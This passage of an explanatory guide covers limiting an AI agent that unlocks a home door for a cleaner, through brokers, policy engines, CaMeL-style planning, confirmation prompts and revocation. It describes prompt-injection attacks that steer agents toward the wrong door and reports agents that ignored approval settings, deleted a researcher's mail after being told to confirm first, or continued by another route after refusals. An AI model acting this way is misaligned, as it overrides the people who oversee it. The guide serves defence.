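Other organizations were at an earlier stage in April 2026, when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed their work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing them. A separate US initiative on standards for AI agents had begun in February. An IETF draft on agent identity combined existing standards, but its security sections had not been written.

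The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, proposed ways for an agent to act openly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating them. Its approach relies on asking the user for approval on a separate device. Otsuka and colleagues object that this can't keep up with autonomous agents. That may be true for a company with thousands of agents, but it matters little for a household that opens the door to a cleaner at most twice a week.

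Workplaces differ because the employer decides who may open the doors. Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, reports that MCP released an extension in June that lets an organization's central sign-in system grant access to approved servers, so employees don't have to consent one by one. This suits a building where the security office makes the rules, but one wrong setting could apply to every employee's agent. Raj's article is a developer's blog post, so a building manager should check the extension's documentation before relying on the extension.

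A household that uses MCP can still get most of the benefit of structured details from a broker. The broker could define a scope label, "cleaner-visit", and store the limits it stands for, which are this door, these hours and at most two unlocks. The agent's token would contain only the label, and the broker would look up the current limits at each request. If the cleaner moved to Wednesdays, the resident could change the stored hours without a new token. This also answers much of the objection to fixed tokens.

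## Checking each request outside the model

The stored limits behind a label such as "cleaner-visit" have no effect until a program checks each request against them. The resident could instead write the limits into the agent's standing instructions, but instructions cannot enforce them. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." A good model will usually follow the instructions, but a hostile message or a misreading can lead it to break the limits.

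A tool call is much easier to check than a conversation, because ordinary software can compare the call's name and inputs with a stored rule and reach the same answer every time, whatever text led the model to make the call. This check enforces the limit as long as the agent has no other way to open the door.

### One unlock through a broker

Suppose the cleaner writes at 10:04 on Tuesday 8 December that she is outside. With a broker between the agent and the lock, the unlock could go like this:

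1. The agent proposes a tool call to unlock the front door for that day's visit. It attaches a token that only the broker accepts.
2. The broker checks the token and looks up the current grant, in case the resident has changed or withdrawn it.
3. It matches "front door" to the identifier of one particular lock, and refuses requests that name a whole room or floor.
4. It compares the action, the lock and the time with the grant, using its own clock.
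5. It looks for evidence of the purpose, such as the cleaner's sign-in with the cleaning company.
6. It reserves one of the two unlocks.
7. It adds the PIN of the remote-only user, which the agent never sees, and sends the command.
8. It records the result and tells the agent whether the door opened.

The request must not change between the check and the command. Silverlock recommends that the software finalize the complete request, authorize it, and execute that same version. If the broker approved "front door" and then let the agent fill in the lock's identifier, the agent could still open the garage.

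Purpose is the hardest condition to check. An agent can write "for the cleaner" on any request, so the system should log the agent's stated reason but not count it as evidence. A sign-in from the cleaner's account is better evidence, though it shows only that someone used the account.

The lock's reply may also get lost, leaving the broker unsure whether the door opened. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the reservation until the service reports what happened, because releasing it could permit an extra use. They acknowledge that holding it indefinitely could block useful work. The cleaner might then be unable to make the trip to the bins, unless the broker can tell from the lock's history whether the door opened.

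*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) distinguishes five levels at which a system can limit an agent to what its task needs. All five apply to the errand.

| Level | What the broker could enforce |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can read the lock's state, lock the door and request an unlock, and has no tool for codes or users |
| Individual calls | It refuses an unlock if the door is already unlocked |
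| Inputs | The only door the agent can name is the front door |
| Data returned | The reply gives the lock's state but not its history or any PIN |
| Delegation | A helper agent receives access for one visit |

Surapani and colleagues also want researchers to judge such systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. A broker that refused every request would get a perfect security score but never let the cleaner in.

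A resident can't assume that the agent's software already checks each request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several agent frameworks, found that they restricted which tools the model could use but by default did not authorize each call. Under those defaults, an agent with an unlocking tool could use it at any time, such as 3:00 on a Sunday.

### Writing the errand as a policy

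A broker's policy engine compares requests with rules. In *Childproofing the Control Plane*, Windley proposes using Cedar, a language for writing access rules, to control an OpenClaw agent connected to Home Assistant. Each rule specifies a requester, a command and a device, and may add conditions about the context. Windley's example rules let the agent adjust the lights and heating, forbid it to unlock doors or disarm the alarm, and let it warm a bedroom only in the evening when someone is home.

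In the same style, the resident's grant could look like this (an illustration, not one of Windley's rules):

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"household",
  action == Action::"lock.unlock",
  resource == Entity::"lock.front_door"
)
when {
  context.weekday == "Tuesday" &&
  context.local_hour >= 10 &&
  context.local_hour < 12 &&
  context.unlocks_this_visit < 2 &&
  context.cleaner_signed_in
};
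```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides one that permits it. Windley's ban on unlocking would therefore override this rule, and the resident would have to exempt the front door from the ban.

Cedar does not keep the time or count unlocks. The broker has to supply the time and the count with each request, so an error in either can lead to a wrong decision. A small error in the rule can do the same. Writing "<= 12" instead of "< 12" would allow unlocks until 12:59.

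The essay shows that such rules are short and readable, but Windley had not yet tried them in a home.

### Letting a model draft the rules

Few residents will write Cedar policies themselves. In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a language model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. Progent checks every call against the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and blocks any call that matches neither.

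The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, which is risky because hostile text may have influenced the proposal. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. It automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's permissions, but requires approval for any that expand them. Suppose someone sends the agent a message claiming that the front door is stuck and asking it to open the garage. A misled model might propose adding the garage, but the solver would flag the addition however persuasive the message was.

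Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the material they read contains hostile instructions. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved hostile tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

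These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions. The errand needs no expansions, so a resident could set Progent to refuse them all automatically.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a less favourable figure for Progent, based on its own AgentDojo run with an adapted version of Progent's released software. Progent let through 20 more of the 629 attacks than the competing system did, so its rate was at least 3.2%. Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack.

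After blocking a call, Progent tells the agent by default to "try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". That is sensible when the agent is looking for a file, but an agent refused at the front door shouldn't look for another way in. Progent can also end the task or notify the user, and either would be a better setting for a lock.

### Keeping the real credentials away from the agent

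Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built MiniScope, a broker for agents that use online accounts. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make. MiniScope works out the smallest set of OAuth permissions that covers the plan and asks the user for any that are missing. It then gives the agent a temporary session token. When the agent makes a call with that token, MiniScope checks the call against the permissions and, if they cover it, forwards it with the user's real credential.

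MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions a task needs by ranking permissions by how many operations each allows and solving an optimization problem. Asking a language model which permissions a task needs worked less well. Commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The same analysis showed that ChatGPT's Gmail connection had requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included deleting email, although the connection was advertised as only reading email.

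MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took, so the checking itself would hardly delay a cleaner. The evaluation covered ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, but no locks. It measured permissions, delay and how often users had to respond, but did not test MiniScope against attacks.

Zhu and colleagues assume that users make sensible choices and that each service does what its documentation describes. MiniScope also can't restrict an agent more narrowly than the service's own permissions allow. If a lock maker offers one permission for all its locks, MiniScope can't stop a misled agent from unlocking the garage, because the call is the same for every lock and only the input differs. The researchers deliberately kept permissions fairly broad to avoid asking users too many questions. They suggest input checks as an extension, which locks need.

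### Fixing the plan before anyone reads the message

Cedar, Progent and MiniScope examine a request after the agent has made it. Information-flow control also tracks where the information behind the request came from and limits what each source may influence. The best-known example for agents is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes how CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that he had proposed two years earlier. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never reads outside material. The quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. In the original design, hostile text could still corrupt the quarantined model's answer. If asked for Bob's email address, it might return the attacker's, and the plan would then send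 Bob's document to the attacker.

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program. For the errand, the program might be:

```
message = next_message()
answer = quarantined_model(
    "Does this say that the cleaner has arrived?",
    message, allowed = ["yes", "no"])
if answer == "yes":
    unlock("front door")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. Anything derived from that value also gets the label, so "answer" carries the label from "message". Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy that can use the labels.

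A message asking to unlock the garage has no effect, because this plan's only unlock command names the front door. The outsider can't add a step or change the target. In the Gemini study, by contrast, the component that read the hostile calendar title also decided what to do next.

The outsider can still influence whether the door opens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, in which untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing paths is followed. A stranger who writes "It's the cleaner, I'm here" gets a "yes", and the door opens. A policy that checked only the input to the unlock command would allow this, since "front door" came from the resident. The policy must also check where the answer came from, and accept a "yes" only if it came from the cleaner's own signed-in account.

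### The cost in completed tasks

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. Later tests by other groups found lower rates. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about 30%. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another rival system, also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that it completed 18 of 48, or 37.5%, with CaMeL's policies switched on.

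The groups used different models, policies and adapted versions of the software, so the spread in their results isn't surprising. Part of the drop in performance occurs because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results. A lock returns little more than "locked", "unlocked" or "jammed", so performance should drop less on the errand than on office work, though none of these tests included a door.

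Strict policies also rule out tasks in which an outsider's information has to affect a protected action, such as letting in a cleaner who sends a message. Garby and colleagues handle these tasks with endorsement, an explicit rule that lets specific untrusted data influence a specific decision. With policies on, their system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Without endorsement, it could no longer complete some of those tasks. Restoring endorsement recovered them but measurably reduced security. For the errand, the resident would endorse only whether the cleaner's signed-in account reports an arrival.

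CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL with no policies, so these figures cover only the effect of fixing the plan in advance, not the effect of the policy a door also needs on who may answer "yes".

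CaMeL has other drawbacks. Tallam and Miller point out that using two models adds delay, which could exceed ten seconds if the second model has to read ten emails, though this errand involves only one short message. CaMeL also treats the user's entire request as trusted, so if a resident pastes a forwarded message into it, the privileged model reads a stranger's text as part of the request. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, a burden CaMeL's developers acknowledge in a passage Willison quotes.

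### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL. The first read a database that contained a hostile instruction, and the second summarized the result and put the summary into its instructions to the third. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the third treated the second's instructions as coming from its user, and its planning model added an email to the attacker.

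A household could reproduce this by having a general assistant pass messages to a separate lock agent. If the assistant writes "Deal with this message from the cleaner" and includes its text, the lock agent's planner treats someone else's words as the resident's.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. Instructions go through one, and anything derived from a tool's output goes through the other, which the receiving planner can't read. Software enforces the separation and preserves the labels. Across the five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the two strongest models.

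Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without outside protection, so this benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL would add. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not show general immunity, because the test did not include attackers who adapt.

Results on AgentDojo may also overstate how well a defence works. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced tasks in which the agent has to adjust as it goes. On these tasks, the success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was 9.0%, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo, and the model's task completion rate fell from about 80% to 53.4%. Meta SecAlign is not an outside check, but Progent's 1.0% also comes from AgentDojo.

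### Keeping the doorbell assistant away from the lock

A simpler precaution is to give the assistant that talks to strangers no control over the door. Amazon describes something like this for Alexa+ Greetings, which lets a Ring doorbell talk with visitors. The assistant uses the camera to judge who is there, for instance by recognizing a delivery uniform, then follows the resident's instructions and takes messages. According to Amazon, "doorbell interactions are separate from your smart home controls."

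If that is accurate, the doorbell's software can't unlock the door when a visitor tells it to. But Amazon's announcement gives no technical detail. The separation could mean that the doorbell assistant has no tools for home devices, or that it has them but is under a rule not to use them for visitors. Having no such tools would be a much stronger protection.

The announcement also does not cover what happens to a visitor's words afterwards. The doorbell assistant records detailed messages for the resident. If another assistant with access to the lock later summarized them, a hostile message could reach that assistant, as the database text reached the third agent in the CaMeL experiment. Residents should find out whether the two assistants share messages or memory.

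The doorbell can also disclose information to visitors. Residents set its greeting instructions by talking to any Alexa device, and Amazon's examples include telling a courier to go through the side gate. A resident who added the gate's code to that instruction would be trusting the assistant to tell only couriers. Denying the doorbell access to the lock's controls would not stop it from telling someone else the code.

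For the errand, the doorbell assistant could send the broker a single fixed signal, "visitor says she is the cleaner", and no free text. The broker would then check for the cleaner's sign-in, and would not open the door on the signal alone.

Silverlock proposes a similar separation within one task. Before an agent receives sensitive data, the surrounding software removes some of the agent's powers, which only a newly authorized task can restore. This is meant to stop data leaks, but a household could adapt it. An agent about to open a stranger's message could keep the right to request a front-door unlock but lose access to the alarm, the calendar and the other locks until the task ends.

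### Wrong rules and ways around the broker

A policy engine enforces a rule as written, including any mistakes in it. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a checker that inspected fields with names such as "recipient" and "email" to determine where a message was going. The email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the checker missed the fields that held the addresses.

Windley's example rules contain a similar slip. The essay lists "cover.open_cover" among Home Assistant's commands, and Home Assistant treats a garage door as a kind of cover, but the rule against opening the garage forbids "garage.open_door". A request using the real command wouldn't match the ban. Cedar would still refuse it unless another rule permitted it, which is a good reason to start by refusing everything instead of listing what to forbid.

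A system can also grant more access than a correct rule allows. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that allows one summary to go to one person, which the system turns into a general permission to send mail. In the errand, the broker might apply the Tuesday rule correctly while holding the password to the resident's whole account. Anyone who broke into the broker would then control every door. Giving the broker a remote-only user on the front-door lock alone would limit the damage.

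Some harmful requests comply with every rule. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, and Zhu and colleagues exclude those that stay within permissions already granted. A stranger who has taken over the cleaner's account could therefore get in on a Tuesday morning. A stricter check requires a person to look at who is outside.

The broker also has to be the agent's only route to the lock. Silverlock's guarantee holds only if the agent's traffic can't bypass the checks, so the proposal controls network connections as well as tool calls. Progent can be bypassed when it runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools, because calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through it.

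In a home, the other route is often something the resident set up earlier and forgot, such as a Home Assistant token in a settings file or a browser still signed in to the lock maker's website. The resident should delete these old tokens and sign out of the old sessions. An agent that can run programs on the computer where the broker stores its PIN may also be able to read the PIN, so the broker should run on a separate device, or at least under an account that the agent can't use.

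The resident can then test the arrangement by asking the agent to do three things that should fail: open the garage, unlock the front door on a Sunday, and unlock it a third time during one visit. It is also worth comparing the lock's history with the broker's log, because a remote unlock that appears only in the lock's history bypassed the broker.

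## Asking a person before the door opens

Confirmation, which means checking with a person before a requested action runs, can catch misuse that a broker can't detect. If a stranger uses the cleaner's stolen login, a resident who looks at the doorbell camera might see that it is the wrong person. Confirmation helps only if the question accurately describes what will happen and the resident still reads it after months of routine visits.

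### From a spoken "yes" to a phone at the door

Forms of confirmation differ mainly in how easily the agent or someone else could answer in place of the person being asked. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Confirmation | What it establishes | How it can fail | Could the agent supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Someone agreed to something | Anyone in the room can answer | Yes |
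| PIN | Someone knows a secret | Others can overhear and reuse it | Yes, once it has seen the PIN |
| Login on a trusted device | Someone unlocked a particular phone, for example with a fingerprint | The owner may approve without reading | No, if the agent can't control the phone |
| Proof of being near the door | A particular phone or key fob is there | A thief may be carrying it | No, if the lock detects it directly |

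Google advises developers not to rely on a plain "yes" for security devices. In the Gemini calendar experiments, devices operated after the user's next ordinary reply, so an assistant can treat a reply as consent even when the user doesn't know what they are agreeing to.

A PIN is better if nobody can keep guessing. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, last updated in July 2026, sets rules for unlocking cars through Alexa. One option combines recognition of the speaker's voice with a personal PIN or a one-time password. The other is a PIN of at least four digits that the carmaker manages. After three wrong attempts in a row, that PIN stops working and the owner has to reset it. Someone guessing a random four-digit PIN therefore has a 0.03% chance of success. These rules cover cars, so a resident can't assume that a door lock has the same protection.

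A service can accept proof that someone is near the door instead of a PIN, or require both. Google's documentation gives the example of a service that asks for confirmation only when a particular key fob isn't close to the door. More homes may soon be able to use a phone as this proof. *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) lists keyless entry among the November updates.

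Being nearby doesn't show that anyone wants the door open, however. The August lock, for example, unlocked the back door for people coming in at the front. In the errand, the cleaner's phone could prove that the cleaner is at the door, while the resident approves the entry remotely on their own phone.

### Where the PIN goes

Google's documentation shows how a lock maker's service can demand a PIN during a voice request:

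1. The resident asks the assistant to unlock the door, and the assistant sends an unlock request to the service.
2. The service leaves the door locked and replies with a challenge, an error message meaning that it needs a PIN.
3. The assistant asks the resident for the PIN.
4. The assistant sends the unlock request again, this time with the PIN inside it.
5. The service checks the PIN. If it is correct, the door unlocks. If it is wrong, the service can ask again or, after too many failures, send the resident to the lock's app.

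The lock maker's service decides whether to open the door, so an assistant that doesn't know the PIN can't skip asking a person for it. But the assistant handles the PIN in readable form. An assistant built from fixed commands can pass it on and discard it. If the assistant is a language model and the PIN enters its context, the model could leak it like any stored door code, or supply it the next time the service requests it, without a person confirming.

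The PIN also contains no information about the request. If the front door and the garage share a PIN, a misled agent could ask for it to open the front door and then use it to open the garage.

A resident can avoid both problems by entering the PIN, or approving with a fingerprint, in a separate app that the model can't read or control. Similarly, the Gemini app hands lock requests over to the Google Home app.

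### Who asks, and what the question shows

The broker should also do the asking, because the agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

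Settings in the agent's own software aren't fully reliable either. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. With a tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. They found no way to prevent this except removing access to the tool. A draft is harmless, so the test doesn't show that Claude would have unlocked a door.

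On 22 October, Anthropic announced that from the following week an automated check would replace individual approvals by default in new sessions of most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A resident who connected a lock before the change, expecting Claude to ask before each unlocking, should test whether it still does.

For the errand, the broker's question might look like this, next to a live picture from the doorbell:

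```
Unlock the FRONT DOOR once, now?

Visitor:  cleaner, signed in at 10:03
Visit:    Tuesday 8 December, 10:00-12:00
Unlocks:  0 of 2 used
Reason:   "forgot my code" (visitor's message, not verified)

This request expires at 10:07.
```

Ordinary software should fill in each line of the question, as with the summary of a new rule, because hostile text could make a model describe a garage request as a routine visit. The software should take the door's name from the lock identifier in the finished request, the visitor's name from the sign-in record, and the time from the broker's clock. The visitor's reason for coming is the hardest line to verify, so the broker should quote it and label it as unverified. If nobody has signed in, the broker should state that in the question instead of leaving out the visitor's line.

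*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording matters. Its 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an agent doing office work. Some requests were harmful only because of what had happened earlier. In one example, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but the report contains raw data the user had said not to share. A household agent could do something similar by sending the cleaning company a visit summary that contains the door code.

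| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

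Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging them could be chance, since only 20 volunteers tested each version. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than any household would see, so the volunteers were probably more suspicious than a resident would be. Even so, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best version.

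### Tying an approval to one exact request

A clear question doesn't help if something can change the request after the resident answers. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that ties each approval to one exact operation. It adds a custodian, a broker that stores the lock's PIN in encrypted form and needs the resident's approval to decrypt it. An unlock would go like this:

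1. The agent proposes an operation, such as unlocking the front door once before 10:07.
2. The custodian adds a random value that it will accept only once, and sends both to the resident's phone.
3. Trusted software on the phone displays the operation. If the resident approves, for example with a fingerprint, the phone signs it.
4. The same approval produces a decryption key. The phone sends the key and the signature to the custodian, encrypted so that the agent can't read them.
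5. The custodian checks the signature, the random value and the time limit. It then decrypts the PIN and sends the command to the lock. The agent learns only the result.

The signature covers a value β, which the phone computes as

β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*))

Here *o* is the full description of the operation, *r* is the random value, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label is fixed text that prevents the signature from being valid for any other purpose. H is a hash function, which condenses data into a short value and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. If the agent changes "front door" to "garage", H(*o*) changes, so β changes and the signature no longer matches. If the agent resends the original approval, the custodian recognizes *r* and refuses. A household PIN protects against neither attack, because the same digits work for every request.

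The protection depends on the phone showing everything that matters in *o*. If the signed description covered all the doors but the screen displayed only "Unlock door?", the resident's approval would also be valid for the garage.

Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol prevents altered and repeated requests under stated assumptions, including that attackers haven't taken over the phone or the custodian. Their prototype added less than a thousandth of a second to each request, but the approval was simulated, so this figure excludes the time a person needs to find the phone and read the question. They leave the burden of asking people to future work, and they acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous request if the resident approves it.

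### How quickly people stop checking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts from the company's coding agent. That rate alone is little evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the requests were probably safe.

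In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 89.6%.

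Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with its automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A resident has more at stake and would see at most two door prompts a week. The resident can also look at the camera, whereas an automated check given only the request can't tell who is outside. Automated review is therefore useful as an additional way to refuse an unlock, but it is a poor substitute for asking the resident. The resident may still tire of prompts if the same agent also asks about every email and calendar entry with an identical button. A door prompt should look different and arrive through a different app.

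People who tire of prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide about permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A broker therefore shouldn't stop asking just because a person has approved ten requests in a row.

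Home Assistant release 0.92 began requiring a PIN to control locks and garage doors through Google Assistant. One user on the project's forum then re-labelled a front-door lock as a "cover", the device type for things like blinds, and the assistant opened it without a PIN. Another user reported doing the same. The thread, *This action requires a security code*, is an anecdote about a few people and doesn't show how common the practice was.

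One of these users couldn't see how to lock up with a single "good night" because the PIN applied to locking as well as unlocking. Another spoke the PIN, and the assistant treated it as a new request. A third found a better compromise by creating a command that could only lock the door and keeping the PIN for unlocking. Designers can reduce the temptation to bypass the PIN by not asking for confirmation of safe actions. To prevent the bypass, the lock's service or the broker should require confirmation for the physical lock, even if it appears elsewhere as another type of device.

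### One approval for each visit

The resident could approve every unlock, every visit, or the whole series of Tuesdays at once.

| What the resident approves | Prompts a year, at most | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unlock | 104 | A person can check the camera every time | The cleaner waits for an answer even after a trip to the bins |
| Each visit, with up to two unlocks before noon | 52 | A person checks the arrival | Nobody checks the second unlock |
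| All Tuesdays | 1 | The cleaner never waits | A stranger with the cleaner's login could get in any week |

Asking the resident to approve each unlock adds little safety if they have just seen the cleaner arrive, and it makes the question more routine. If the resident approves all of the cleaner's Tuesday visits at once, software is left to recognize who is at the door, which is the decision it handles worst.

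Some evidence suggests that people consider larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

Yan's study suggests that approving actions in advance can be riskier than deciding on each one. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excess ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four broad categories, such as spending money, and blocked only about 40%.

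The rules themselves weren't the main cause. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Yan doesn't establish why the rates differed, and assignment to the groups was not fully random because later participants all joined the group with rules. The "never" rules stopped every excess action they covered. A resident should therefore settle the clear cases in advance, with "never" for the garage and for creating codes, and keep "ask" for arrivals.

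For this errand, one approval per visit seems the best balance. Most weeks the cleaner types a personal code and the broker sends no prompt, so there would usually be far fewer than 52 prompts a year. When the agent has to help, the resident checks the camera and approves up to two unlocks before noon. SUDP could express this as a single approval with a two-use limit and an expiry time. The second unlock should still require the cleaner's sign-in or phone at the door, and the broker should prompt the resident again if neither is present. A resident with a child at home alone might reasonably prefer to approve each unlock separately.

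### When nobody answers

Suppose the cleaner asks to come in while the resident is on a flight. If the resident hasn't answered by the time the request expires, the broker should leave the door shut. If silence counted as consent, the best time to attack would be while the resident was away, and a stranger could learn when that was from an out-of-office reply.

Hossain and colleagues applied a similar rule in the automated part of their system, which distinguishes requests that break a rule from those for which it lacks evidence. The version they tested blocked both kinds of request.

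The resident can make refusals less of a burden by planning for them:

- If they know they will be away, they can approve that one visit beforehand, with the usual hours and limit and on condition that the cleaner signs in. This is a deliberate decision, unlike silence.
- They can name another adult for the broker to ask, such as a partner or a neighbour, who sees the same question and the same picture. Another AI agent shouldn't fill this role. SUDP allows an agent to approve requests, but a second model could be misled by the same message.
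- The agent can tell the cleaner that it has asked someone and when the request will expire, so that the wait doesn't look like a failure, as it did to some Grey users.

The broker also has to handle refusals and late replies. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. A misled household agent might keep asking until the resident tapped "yes" to stop the notifications. After a refusal, the broker should accept no more requests for that visit unless the resident reopens it.

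A late "yes" carries a different risk. Zhou and Zhang point out that delayed operations can still run after their approvals are no longer valid. If the resident lands at 11:30 and taps "approve" on the question from 10:05, the cleaner may have gone home and someone else may be on the step. The broker should discard that answer and, if anyone is still waiting, ask again with a new picture.

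## Revoking access and recovering from failure

The broker can discard a late approval by itself, but revoking a whole grant, which means ending it before it expires, takes more work. Suppose the cleaner leaves the job in March, or the resident stops trusting the agent. By then, the agent may have obtained several tokens, passed some of its access to a helper agent and scheduled next week's unlock. If someone gave it more power than the errand needs, it may also have created door codes. A "disconnect" button in the agent's app may end only some of these.

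### What has to end with the grant

| What may remain | Why it can outlast the grant | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access token | The lock or its service may accept it until it expires | Revoke it, or give it a short life |
| Its refresh token | The agent can exchange it for new access tokens | Revoke it with the server that issued it |
| Tokens passed to other agents | Cancelling the first agent's token may leave them working | Revoke each one, or have the broker check the original grant at every request |
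| Door codes it created | The lock checks the digits, not the token | Delete them, then check at the lock |
| Users it added | They have their own logins or PINs | Remove them and any codes they created |
| Queued actions | Another program runs them later | Cancel them, and have the broker check the grant again when they run |
| Codes in its memory | Old conversations, summaries and backups may contain copies | Change the code at the lock, then delete the notes |

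A helper agent may keep working after the agent that hired it has changed its plan. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source. A door code saved in an agent's notes is one such result. Changing the code makes every copy useless, while deleting the note removes only one.

The grant recommended for the errand leaves little to revoke, because the agent's token works only with the broker and the agent can't create codes or add users. The resident has to revoke that token, its refresh token and any helper's token, and cancel any scheduled unlocks.

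### Why a door code outlives its token

Suppose the agent had permission to create codes. The lock maker's service would check the agent's token once, when the agent requested a code, and the lock would then store the code. If the resident revoked the token on Thursday, the keypad would still accept the code on Friday, because the lock checks only the digits.

Zhu and Wang (2026) study this problem more generally in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. A permitted request can return something with authority of its own, such as a credential, an account or another agent. In one of their examples, a task is allowed to spend twenty dollars on an isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment, order and delivery all pass their checks, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential.

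Their remedy is to quarantine each new resource. A broker receives the resource, queries the provider to find out what it can actually do, and activates it only if that fits the task's limits. The agent never gets the underlying credential, only a reference that works through the broker. With a door code, this would hide the digits from the agent, but the lock would already accept them. If the code had no end date, the broker would also have to delete it.

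Zhu and Wang count a resource as ended only when the system has authoritative proof that nobody can use it. For a door code, that proof could be the lock's own list of users or a failed attempt to use the code at the keypad. A refund isn't enough, because the credential may still work. An agent's claim that it deleted something, the removal of a local name, and the disappearance of an item from a screen are also insufficient. An app's message can be wrong too, as when the Danalock's app confirmed revocations that had never reached the lock.

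A request that times out may still succeed. If the agent's request for a code times out just before the resident revokes the grant, the lock could create the code after the revocation. Zhu and Wang's design looks up the original request by its identifier and quarantines any late result.

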